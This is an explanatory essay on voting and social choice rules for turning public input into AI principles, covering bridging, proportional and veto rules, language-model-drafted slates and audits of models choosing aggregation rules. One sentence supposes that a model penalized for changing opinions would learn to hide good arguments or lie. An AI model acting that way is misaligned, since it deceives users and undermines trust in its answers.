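In 2025, Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed *maximum equal approval* as an alternative to the two options considered so far, in which an AI either adopts one side's value or has no principle on the subject. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the AI should give the answer that the largest possible share of people on each side would call a fair account of their view, with that share equal across sides.

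The proposal applies the idea behind the minimum rule to answers instead of values. People who will never agree on abortion may still agree on what a good answer about it looks like. The proposal also compares answers only within one topic, so an answer about abortion never competes with a statement about politeness.

Stray rejected the simpler aim of an AI that never changes anyone's political views. People sometimes should change their minds, and a model penalized every time it shifted someone's opinion would learn to hide good arguments, or to lie, whenever the facts might persuade somebody.

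The formal definition has two steps. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer receives from each side.

1. Discard every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other side. The answers left are called the Pareto frontier.
2. From these, choose the answer with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

Discarding comes first because otherwise an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as perfectly balanced. The 2026 ratings illustrate this. GPT also wrote answers from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table shows each answer's average approval across all 20 issues and the share of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

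| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

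On these averages, the two sides approve of Grok's answers as evenly as they do the balanced ones, but both sides like Grok's answers less, so they drop out at the first step. Each issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The scores are averages of five-point ratings, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so the typical reader approved of the balanced answers only mildly.

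On average, people's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to readers who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Such people don't see a balanced answer as a compromise, because they don't accept that the question is open.

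The study also divided people separately on each issue instead of once for the whole process. Views on labor unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main liberal-conservative scale, so a single set of opinion groups, as on Polis, could miss how people divide on those issues.

A public process could borrow the method by having participants rate sample answers on disputed topics, as participants in OpenAI's 2025 process did, and then scoring each side separately. Participants could also vote on a statement of the method itself, such as "On disputed questions, the AI should give an answer that most people on each side would call fair." That statement might well pass a bridging rule that rejects every position on the questions themselves.

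The method works less well for deciding what an AI should do than for deciding what it should say. An AI can describe both sides of a debate about privacy, but it cannot both report a user's crime and keep it secret. Participants in the 2023 experiment proposed a statement on this choice, and writing a paragraph for each side would not settle it. Approval also does not show that an answer is true. The study asked about values and avoided questions of fact. The researchers expect readers to penalize misleading arguments, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they have not tested this.

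Stray and colleagues also address the political objection that treating two sides equally when one has much more power may preserve the existing order. They reply that weighing both sides' approval equally gives the smaller side more influence than its numbers would, that favoring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often dispute which side has the power. The first reply is the strongest, but equal weighting helps only groups already recognized as a side.

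An answer that included every position would be too long, so one proposed test uses group size to decide which positions must appear. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n people, every group of at least n/k people with similar views should have a position that represents it. With room for two positions, a group needs half the population to be sure of a place, and with room for five it needs a fifth. A community of 2% would have that guarantee only in an answer that covered at least 50 positions.

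## Rules that give minorities a share or a veto

A bridging rule lets a group keep a statement off the list but not get one on. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has two families of rules that try to do more for minorities. Proportional rules give like-minded voters a share of the list that matches their numbers. Veto rules let them block a matching share of the statements they like least. Neither requires the organizer or its software to sort people into groups beforehand, because the guarantee covers any set of people who turn out to agree.

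### A guaranteed place on the list

Suppose 1,000 people vote and the list has room for four statements. A majority of 700 approve only A1, A2, A3 and A4, while the other 300 approve only B1, B2, B3 and B4. Ranking by overall approval fills the list with the four A statements. Scoring by the product or the minimum of the two groups' approval rates gives every statement zero, because one group never approves it, so the list stays empty and the default applies to everything.

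*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced a condition for electing committees called *justified representation*. With n voters and k places, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one place. A list violates the condition if at least n/k voters approve the same statement but none of them approves anything on the list. Here n/k is 250, so a list of four A's fails, and a list that passes must include at least one B for the 300 and at least one A for the 700.

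The condition is weaker than it sounds, because it fails only when no member of the group approves any statement on the list. If 51 of the 300 also approved A1, the remaining 249 would be too few to claim a place. Aziz and colleagues therefore define a stronger version, *extended justified representation*. If 500 people all approve the same two statements, at least one of them must approve two statements on the list, and the requirement rises in the same way for larger groups. By this standard, the 700 deserve at least two places and are 50 people short of a third.

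More than one list can meet either condition. *Proportional approval voting*, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, picks the list with the most points. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first statement they approve on the list, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth.

| List | Points from the 700 | Points from the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A's | 1,458 | 0 | 1,458 |
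| Three A's, one B | 1,283 | 300 | 1,583 |
| Two A's, two B's | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |
| One A, three B's | 700 | 550 | 1,250 |
| Four B's | 0 | 625 | 625 |

Three A's and one B win because a first B adds 300 points, one for each of 300 people, while a fourth A adds only 175, a quarter point for each of 700. Among rules that award points in this way, only Thiele's series always satisfies the extended condition, but finding the best list is computationally hard when the pool is large. Thiele also suggested a quick method that builds the list one statement at a time. Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s, but it can violate even the basic condition.

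### How a consensual statement uses up a minority's share

Suppose someone proposes "The AI should be honest" and 95% of each group approve. Once that statement is on the list, at most 50 people approve of nothing on it, too few to be entitled to a place. A list of honesty, A1, A2 and A3 therefore satisfies both justified representation and extended justified representation.

Proportional approval voting goes further and chooses this list. Most of the 300 already have one approved statement on it, so B1 would add only half a point for each of them, about 158 points in total. A third A statement would add about 178, so the rule chooses that instead. The 300 had a statement of their own on the list until someone proposed a principle that almost everyone wanted.

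The rule counts the honesty statement as the minority's share of the list, even though the 700 also approve it, along with the other three statements. One could defend the result, since 300 people out of 1,000 deserve just over one of the four places and most of them do approve the honesty statement.

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, found this problem in real Polis conversations. Most of their datasets contained several comments that nearly everyone approved, which made the guarantees trivial to satisfy. They removed every comment with more than 60% approval before testing their methods, and they think organizers who want to look beyond uncontroversial comments might do the same.

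An organizer writing principles can hardly drop honesty. It could put the widely approved statements on the list first, then share out a fixed number of extra places without counting the statements already there. With three extra places in the example, the 300 get B1 back, alongside honesty and two A's. The organizer would also have to choose how many places to set aside and what counts as widely approved.

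Without such a step, justified representation would probably have changed nothing in 2023. With 95 places and 1,002 voters, a group of 11 would have been large enough to claim a place. But every statement above the cut-off had at least 72% approval in both opinion groups, so hardly anyone can have rejected them all. Even if 11 people had been left out, only one or two of them would have voted on the statement they all agreed with, because each participant voted on only about an eighth of the pool.

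Sparse voting is a problem for proportional rules in general because they need to know which statements the same people approve. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the organizer decides in advance which statements each person will see, the number of voters needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements could then require about 2,000 times as many voters. They propose using earlier votes to choose what new voters see, as Polis already does in part. In 39 tests based on 13 Polis conversations, with 20 votes per person, their best method reached the level that guarantees extended justified representation 83% of the time. Ranking by overall approval reached that level in 62% of the tests, even though it used every vote.

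### Slates that a language model writes

Proportional rules can only choose from what participants have proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to add options. People describe their opinions in their own words. The model then writes new statements that a large enough part of the group should rate highly, and predicts how each person would rate any given statement.

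*Balanced justified representation* also changes the definition of fairness. The method matches each person to one statement and each statement to the same number of people. A group of n/k people has a complaint if they all rate the same other statement higher than any of them rates their own match. The honesty statement can now represent only 250 people, so it can no longer satisfy everyone's claim at once.

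This helps only if people give ratings. With plain approvals, the organizer could match 250 of the 300 to honesty and the rest to the A statements, and those 50 would be too few to complain. If the 300 rate B1 at 5 out of 5 and honesty at 3, they can complain, because honesty captures only part of their view. Polis-style votes of agree, disagree or pass could not reveal that preference.

In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues used the method to turn the written opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. They then matched the statements to a new sample of 100 people in equal groups. Of these, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their statement, and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result on a subject where a bridging rule would find few statements with support across opposing groups. Another pilot of the method, with hundreds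 of participants, produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

A balanced slate also gives each view space in proportion to its support. In a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) consider a group of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each side leaves nobody out, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The paper's balanced rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the majority's view.

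### Should a group pay for its vetoes?

Most proportional rules count only approvals, so they treat indifference and opposition the same way. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds disapprovals and mentions the Anthropic and CIP process as one place where people cast such votes. In its opening example, 100 voters fill ten places. Sixty of them approve 17 options. The other 40 disapprove of seven of these, are neutral on the remaining ten, and approve ten options of their own, on which the 60 are neutral.

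Counting only approvals can put all seven of the options the 40 dislike on the list. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals instead chooses the ten options that the 60 like and the 40 don't mind, but the 40 still get nothing they want. Their numbers entitle them to four of the ten places, though it is less clear whether keeping out the seven options they dislike should count toward those four.

Kraiczy and colleagues model both answers. In one, blocking an option counts as much for a voter as getting one included, so the 40 might get fewer than four places. In the other, blocking and representation are separate rights. Opponents of an option impose a "virtual tax" that makes it harder for its supporters to include, but a group does not lose its share by objecting to something else.

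Separate rights to a share and a veto seem better suited to AI principles. If blocking used up a group's share, a religious minority that faced ten hostile statements would have less influence left for its own proposals than one that faced none, and other participants could cause this by submitting hostile statements. Kraiczy and colleagues note that in the model where blocking uses up influence, voters may also use it to stop options that had no chance anyway, and they take some steps to reduce this problem.

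### Moulin's proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin developed the idea of a veto proportional to a group's size in the early 1980s. Voters rank all the options, and a group can block an option if the share of options that every member ranks above it, plus the group's share of the voters, is greater than 1. For example, if 35 of 100 voters have the same three least-favorite options out of ten, they can block all three. The options that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*.

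This distinguishes two cases with the same approval share. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people approve "The AI should use humor" and 70 approve "The AI should treat miracles as legends". Suppose both are in a pool of 100 statements. The 30 devout people all rank the statement about miracles last, so they all prefer the other 99 to it. That is enough to veto it, since a group of 30 needs more than 70. The 30 who dislike humor agree on little else, so there is no set of more than 70 statements that they all prefer to the one about humor, and it survives.

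However, a group's veto depends on the pool of statements, so whoever controls the pool can change what the group can block. If someone adds 50 statements that the devout find even worse, the devout will rank 99 of the 150 statements, or 66%, above the one about miracles, and they can no longer block it. Moderation therefore matters as much to a veto rule as to a bridging score.

Moulin's rule can also fail by selecting an option that nobody approves, because it picks whatever is left after the vetoes. In a small version of a case that Dong and colleagues describe, three people consider four options. Each person ranks a different one of the first three options last and approves the other two. All three people disapprove of the fourth option and rank it third. Each person alone can veto their last choice, so the first three options are eliminated, even though two of the three people approve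 each of them, and the fourth is selected.

### Vetoes that take account of approval

Dong and colleagues adapt the veto for cases where people both rank options and say which ones they approve. Their *disapproval veto core* keeps Moulin's condition and adds that nobody may help to block an option they approve. Like Moulin's rule, it protects minorities but does not require an option to have much support, so it would still accept the unloved fourth option.

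Their preferred rule, the *approval-weighted veto core*, measures the objectors against an option's supporters instead of against everybody. A group of objectors can block an option if:

objectors ÷ approvers > 1 − (share of the options that all the objectors prefer to it)

If more people object to an option than approve it, the left side is above 1 and the option always fails. Every option that passes therefore has the approval of at least half the voters. The rule also rejects any option that nobody approves. The table shows what share of the options a group of objectors can be sure of blocking when there are 100 voters.

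| Size of the group | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version | Disapproval veto core with everyone's veto doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30 | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 45 | 45% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling everyone's veto would also guarantee majority approval, but it would give a group of ten twice its proportional power. The approval-weighted rule keeps small groups close to their proportional share and gives extra power only to large ones.

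Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets. One is a set of 600 simulated elections, and the other four cover the kinds of case below. But for the kidney donations and self-driving cars, they calculated each person's votes from the weights that person gave to different considerations.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority support accepted an option that a united minority could block | Disapproval veto core accepted an option with under half the voters' approval |
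|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Who should get a donated kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Policies for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted version did neither in any of the five datasets. The plain version's failures were often severe, and in the typical election the least popular option it accepted had 4% approval. Yet the approval-weighted version accepted about as many options as majority support did, so protecting minorities did not shorten the lists much.

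Of these, the AI responses are the closest to AI principles. But Dong and colleagues ask which options society should tolerate, and someone later chooses which of those to use, while principles on a list all apply at once. Their third test, which rejects an option when a clearly better one exists, therefore also fits principles poorly. If everyone approves of honesty, that is no reason to leave out a privacy principle that 90% approve of.

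A veto also doesn't let a minority add statements of its own. In the example of the 700 and the 300, suppose everyone in each group ranks the eight statements the same way, with the 300 putting A4 last, A3 next to last, and so on. The disapproval veto core then accepts A1 and A2, while the approval-weighted version accepts only A1. The 300 have removed much of what they dislike, but no B statement can pass either rule while the 700 object.

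### A veto over the whole list

Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, apply the veto to a list of fixed length. They contrast a buffet, where people can leave dishes they dislike, with a university department's ten binding guidelines on supervising PhD students. Every member must follow all ten guidelines, so each group has reason to care about how many it strongly dislikes. A constitution for an AI is much more like the guidelines than the buffet.

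They show that a veto over lists is proportional selection in reverse. An organizer can reverse everyone's ranking and elect the statements to discard with a proportional method, such as the single transferable vote, in which voters' support passes to their next choice once their favorite has won or dropped out. In the example, four of the eight statements must go. The 300 voters are enough to elect one reject, and they choose A4, while the 700 elect three of the B's. That leaves A1, A2, A3 and one B, the same split as under proportional approval voting.

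The two approaches give different results when the pool is much larger than the list. Choosing 95 statements from 275 means rejecting 180. Under the list veto, a group with 30% of the voters that agrees on what it dislikes could reject about 54 statements, but would have no right to fill any of the 95 places. Proportional inclusion would give the same group about 28 places and no right to reject anything. Auditors may also find the list veto hard to check, because deciding whether a given list respects it is coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

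### The Habermas Machine and its voting rule

A veto can also help to choose a single statement. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses a language model to draft 16 statements that a group might share, based on the members' written opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner under the Schulze method, a pairwise method that HABERMOLT's website also uses. It does this four times. The members then rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method is used again to choose the final statement. Groups that used the system moved toward a common position.

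*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that Schulze is unsuitable for this because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but that was an average across their experiments and doesn't guarantee any particular group influence.

Tessler and colleagues chose Schulze because near-identical options cannot distort its result. The critics object to this same property. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone sees as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51 of 100 people slightly prefer the insult, Schulze selects it. Under the proportional veto, any two people who dislike the insult can block it, because they prefer the other 99% of the drafts to it.

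Under the proposed replacement, randomly chosen people take turns crossing out the statement they like least from a sampled set of drafts until only one remains. By the published formula, guaranteeing a 95% chance of coming within ten percentage points of the veto core takes about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many people, but 20 of each were enough in simulations.

Those simulations used 100 invented people and 100 statements for each of six political topics. They measured the share of voters one would have to ignore in each objecting group before nobody could block the chosen statement. On abortion, this share averaged 0.0008 for a veto rule of this kind, 0.0108 for Schulze and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first choices. Schulze's average was more than ten times the veto rule's but still only about one voter in a hundred, so the danger in the insult example seems to have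 been rare in these data.

Asking a language model to write the common ground directly was riskier. With a politically mixed population, the model did almost as well as the veto rule. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives and the model was given only the topic, the figure for abortion rose to 0.28. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered it to 0.11. An organizer who lets a model draft the consensus depends on the model's assumptions about who is voting. The veto rule has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the instructions for the drafts decides what counts as a fringe statement.

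### Conflicting principles

A proportional list can contain contradictions. If 600 people want an AI to put liberty first and 400 want it to put the common good first, a long enough list will include both. Aziz, Guo and Lederer warn that proportional inclusion may force contradictory points into a joint statement when people are strongly polarized. Including both views is a merit in a summary of public opinion, and generative social choice is designed to do so, but somebody has to resolve the contradiction if the list is used to instruct an AI.

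If nobody resolves the conflicts between principles, training will resolve them in a way that the list does not show. Constitutional AI compares responses under one principle at a time, so opposed principles produce opposed comparisons. Suppose the list has three principles that favor cautious answers and one that favors bold ones, and the grader uses them equally often. Three-quarters of the comparisons will favor the cautious answer. A chatbot trained to score well with a preference model built on those comparisons would probably give the cautious answer nearly every time. The minority's principle would be on the published list but have almost no effect.

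Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study a mathematical version of this problem. Each person's view is a set of weights on features of the options, such as caution or brevity, and the organizer combines everyone's weights into one rule for repeated use. The usual method is to average the weights. If 70% of people put a weight of +1 on caution and 30% put −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. A rule with any positive weight on caution ranks every pair of answers as the majority would, so the minority never gets its way. Feffer and colleagues documented this effect in 2023.

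Baharav and colleagues propose averaging the directions of people's weights instead. In the example, the two groups point in opposite directions, and the new rule settles 54 degrees from the majority and 126 degrees from the minority. If the options vary evenly in all directions, it then agrees with the majority on 70% of comparisons and with the minority on 30%. Under that assumption, they prove that the method agrees with every group at least in proportion to its size. On three real datasets in their original form, people's weights were so similar that every method met this standard. The methods differed only after the researchers selected voters and cases to create more disagreement.

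In the extreme case, the groups differ only about caution, so the compromise can move away from the majority only by giving weight to something neither group asked for, such as brevity. That feature ends up with more weight than caution, about 0.81 against 0.59. The guarantee is also a small concession to the minority, since 30% agreement is less than the 50% a coin toss would give.

An organizer could rank the principles instead of leaving the conflict to training. But ranking liberty above the common good, or the reverse, decides the question that the proportional list left open, and a majority vote on the ranking would take away most of what the minority had gained. Narrower wording sometimes helps, for instance if each principle applies only when the user has asked for that point of view. It does not help when the AI must choose between actions, such as reporting a user's crime or keeping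 it secret.

The remaining option is to train several models on different lists, so that each list can be consistent. The 300 would then have a model that followed all four B statements, if a developer were willing to pay for it. But the 700 could still use the other model in ways that affected the 300.

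## Who should choose the rule, and how to expose the choice

An organizer who doesn't want to choose the rule could let the participants vote on it. Someone must then decide how to count that vote, and a vote on that would need its own rule, a difficulty called the regress problem.

The regress would be harmless if every reasonable way of counting the vote on rules gave the same answer. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example where it does not. Suppose 19 people must choose one of four drafts of a principle:

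| People | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, picks D. A runoff between the two drafts with the most first choices picks C, which beats D by 13 to 6. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, picks A with 36 points. A Condorcet rule picks the draft that would beat each of the others head-to-head, which is B.

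Now suppose the 19 people vote on which rule to use, and each ranks the rules by the drafts they produce. The six who like D best put plurality first, the five who like C best put the runoff first, and so on. The ballots have the same pattern as before, so each of the four rules wins when the organizer counts by it. Another vote on how to count this one would change nothing. Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous votes, only dictatorship always selects itself against any set of rivals when there are three or more options.

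A vote between majority support and a bridging rule could also fail to settle the choice. Suppose all 700 members of one opinion group expect to gain from majority support, and all 300 members of the other expect to gain from a bridging rule. If the vote is decided by majority, majority support wins. If it is decided by a bridging rule, both proposals score zero because each has no support in one of the groups, and the decision goes back to the organizer.

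### Rules that a group would keep

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a voting rule *self-stable* if a group voting under that rule would not replace it.

In the model, a group will vote on a proposed change, and a rule s is the number of votes the change needs to pass. When people consider the rule, they know only how likely they are to want the change. Each prefers the s that gives them the best chance of getting their way. A rule s is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than s people prefer s′ to s.

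People who are more likely than the others to want change prefer a low s. If everyone is equally likely to want change and the group has an odd number of members, majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even when all of them are very conservative. This is because each person is more likely to be on the larger side of any split.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one example from Barberà and Jackson, three of five people prefer that a change require two votes, one prefers three, and one prefers four. If the rule is two votes, the last two can raise it to three, but the first three can then lower it back to two. A rule of four votes fails because four people prefer three, and everyone wants to abandon a rule of one or five.

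Many constitutions deal with this by making it harder to change the rule than to make ordinary decisions. In the model, a group that decides by majority and changes its rule only by unanimous vote is always stable. Majority rule gives members the highest total chance of getting their way, so any other rule would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would vote against it. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In one example, 11 of 16 people would vote to replace majority rule with a lower threshold.

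California once had the reverse arrangement. School bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote.

Self-stability is a useful test for an organizer that plans to repeat its process, since participants who would use a rule to vote for replacing it have little reason to accept its results. But a stable rule may not be a good one, and Barberà and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better. The same group of 16 people has four self-stable rules, requiring 6, 12, 13 and 14 votes. Requiring unanimity for amendments would also protect many starting rules besides majority rule, so whoever chose the first rule would keep much of their influence. The model leaves out bridging rules because it covers only rules that count votes without considering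 which groups the voters belong to.

The model implies that the vote on the rule should come before participants see the statements. Once people know which side they are on, the vote on the rule repeats the vote on the issue, so participants who have already seen the statements would mostly be voting on them again. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* cites studies of real elections in which voters preferred the rules that helped their candidate.

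### Letting each person apply their own rule

Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* proposes a method that doesn't require people to agree on a rule. Each person names the rule they think is right. The organizer applies each person's rule to the same votes and adopts the result that comes out most often.

The earlier statement about putting individual liberty above the common good was approved by 51% of voters but supported by only one of three opinion groups. Suppose 40 of 100 people think majority support is the right rule, 35 prefer the Polis score and 25 prefer a 75% threshold. The statement passes under majority support and fails under the other two rules. If each person's vote follows their preferred rule, the statement loses 60 to 40, even though majority support is the most popular rule.

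Dietrich concedes that people could easily manipulate this method. Supporters of the statement would do best to choose majority support as the rule, even if they prefer another. Collecting everyone's choice of rule before anyone writes a statement would make manipulation harder, but people would still have to understand several rules well enough to choose one.

### Choosing the most consistent rule

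*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes basing the choice on the votes themselves:

1. List the acceptable rules.
2. Split the voters at random into two groups.
3. Apply each rule to the two groups separately and measure how much its two results disagree.
4. Repeat this with more random splits, and use the rule with the least disagreement on average.

A result should not depend much on which people happened to take part. For rankings, the disagreement between two halves of the voters is the number of pairs of options they put in opposite order, plus half a point for each pair that either half ties. For a list of principles, an organizer could use the share of all selected statements that appear on only one half's list. If each half selects 50 statements and 40 are the same, the two lists contain 60 different statements, 20 of which are on only one list, so the disagreement is one-third.

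When the researchers generated votes from a known true ranking, the most consistent rules also came closest to the truth. They then examined 25 US city elections that had used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate. In 21 of them, some rule gave the same ranking in both groups in every split, but that rule varied by election. Instant runoff was sometimes the least consistent rule. The method also supports both changes that Formula One made to its points system between 1991 and 2018, since each made the season's ranking more consistent.

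The main objection is that a consistent rule can be unfair. An organizer that ignored the votes and always published the same list would be perfectly consistent. The researchers exclude such cases by considering only rules that treat all voters and all options alike, but such a rule can still ignore a minority every time. In the earlier example with groups of 700 and 300, ranking by overall approval would fill the list with the majority's statements in practically every split.

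The test may also count against bridging rules because they score each group on fewer votes. With 120 votes on a statement, the Polis score had a margin of error of about 0.12 in the earlier example, compared with 0.06 for overall approval. Researchers found a similar pattern in peer review when they compared six ways of combining reviewers' scores for 119 proposals for telescope time. Disagreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), was 0.364 when they averaged the scores and 0.444, the worst of the six, when they used each proposal's lowest score. The lowest score depends on a single reviewer, much as the minimum rule depends on a single group.

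Choosing a rule after the votes are in would normally let the organizer pick the one that produces its favorite list. This procedure prevents that only if the organizer has decided beforehand which rules are acceptable and how to measure disagreement. If some voters rank an option higher, the most consistent rule may change to one that ranks the option lower, though this was rare in the experiments. The method also doesn't account for people who change their votes because they know how the organizer will pick the rule.

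### Handing the choice to a language model

An organizer could also give the votes to a language model and ask for a fair result, but Du's August 2026 audit shows why this is risky. The audit separates the ability to execute a rule from the authority to choose one. Its two rules, highest total rating and highest minimum rating, resemble overall approval and the minimum rule.

Du gave three models 2,000 sets of ratings, half random and half from real film ratings. Each set contained two users' ratings of five options. In one version of the prompt, nobody said who should choose how to combine the ratings. In the second, the users kept that choice, and in the third they gave it to the model. This produced 18,000 responses.

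When Du named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When users left the choice to the models and the two rules gave different results, the models always made a recommendation, but they did not all favor the same rule. The table shows how often their recommendations matched the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, choice unassigned | Random ratings, choice handed over | Film ratings, choice unassigned | Film ratings, choice handed over |
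|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. An organizer who let a model choose the rule could therefore get a different one by switching models, or even by asking again.

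When the users kept the choice, the models nearly always set out the options and asked. If both users had the same favorite, GPT recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%, so the models were not just refusing to help. The audit covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings, so the percentages may not carry over to a thousand people voting on statements. Even then, the organizer should name the rule and use software only to apply it, which takes little effort.

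### What disclosure can remove

The argument that organizers hold hidden power has three premises: defensible rules give different lists, the organizer picks the rule, and participants neither choose the rule nor see what it changes. The methods above weaken the second premise but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose the method. Disclosure mainly affects the other two.

Before the first vote, an organizer can publish the score, how it will form groups and treat passes, and the cut-off or list length. It still picks the rule, but it can no longer do so by comparing the finished lists. It should also announce what it will do if the rule selects too few or too many statements, such as two or two hundred. Otherwise it may have a good excuse to change the rule once it knows who would benefit. Anthropic and CIP set a partial example in 2023 by agreeing on their moderation criteria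 in advance.

If the organizer publishes the raw votes, outsiders can test the first premise with a recount. Anthropic and CIP released their votes, and OpenAI released the data from its 2025 exercise. For a process on Polis, the organizer should also publish each person's opinion group, since nobody can reconstruct the original groups from the exported data. Privacy limits what the organizer can release, because a person's votes on religion and politics, combined with their age and location, may reveal who they are. Few participants will recount the votes, so the raw data does little for them.

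Reporting the results under several rules would help them more. This is how such a report might look for the six statements used earlier to compare bridging scores:

| Statement | Majority support | 75% threshold | Polis score, cut-off 0.723 | Minimum rule, cut-off 0.70 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: admit uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selected by every rule |
| U: refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on the rule |
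| T: don't lecture | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| S: keep answers short | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends on the rule |
| Q: object to offensive jokes | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| R: discuss any legal subject | No | No | No | No | Rejected by every rule |

The labels directly measure the organizer's power. If only three statements in a pool of 275 depended on the rule, the first premise would be true but hardly matter, whereas forty would leave the organizer with a lot to explain. Some differences come from how strict the cut-offs are, so the report should also compare lists of equal length. When each list has two places, P is the only statement that every rule selects, and Q now fails under every rule, as R already did.

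An organizer should also label statements whose place on the list depends largely on chance. To find them, it can repeatedly draw random samples of its participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recount the votes each time. A statement that makes the list in 55% of these recounts is close to a coin toss, whichever rule the organizer uses.

Researchers have already compared rules this way after the fact. Blair and colleagues reported the top comment in the Seattle minimum wage conversation under three measures. Konya and colleagues went further in their project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and accepted statements that did well under either of two methods.

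Publishing the rejected statements with the reasons for their rejection helps people who wonder why their value is missing. The organizer could say whether moderators removed a statement, most voters rejected it, one group blocked it, or staff dropped it after the vote. Huang and colleagues gave reasons for a few of the statements that failed in 2023. OpenAI explained why it declined or postponed some popular proposals, including one for more tailored political content. Such explanations show participants what the organizer's decisions changed but give them no control over those decisions.

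Participants also need an explanation of the rule before they vote. One or two sentences can be enough, such as "A statement is selected only if at least 70% of every group agree. If you pass, you count as not agreeing." This corrects the mistaken belief that any majority wins, but it may also encourage tactical voting. If the list has a fixed length, someone who cares about one statement could disagree with all the others to help it get selected. One person doing this has little effect, but an organized group could distort the list.

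### The case for letting the organizer choose

People who signed up to say how a chatbot should behave may not want to compare formulas. Dietrich lists several objections to relying on a group's own views about procedure: people may not be competent to judge procedures, may not be willing to look beyond their own interests, and may hide their real views unless the rule they believe in helps their side. Dietrich replies to the first objection that members may know their group and its problem better than an outside theorist does. An organizer can also ask about results instead of formulas, for example "If 60% of people want a principle but most members of one group reject it, should the AI follow it?"

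Publishing several lists could also let a developer adopt the bridging list and then quote the majority list whenever that suited it better. The developer can avoid this suspicion by naming the binding list before the vote and presenting the others only for comparison. Losing groups could still point to a list on which they had won, which might make the result harder to accept. But they would have a real grievance to discuss, and without the other lists they might never know about it.

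Experts understand the rules better, but they disagree about which is best. At a July 2010 workshop on voting procedures, specialists voted on 18 rules. Laslier reports in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* that approval voting won and plurality received no support. Experts may therefore be most useful for ruling out bad methods and explaining what the remaining ones favor.

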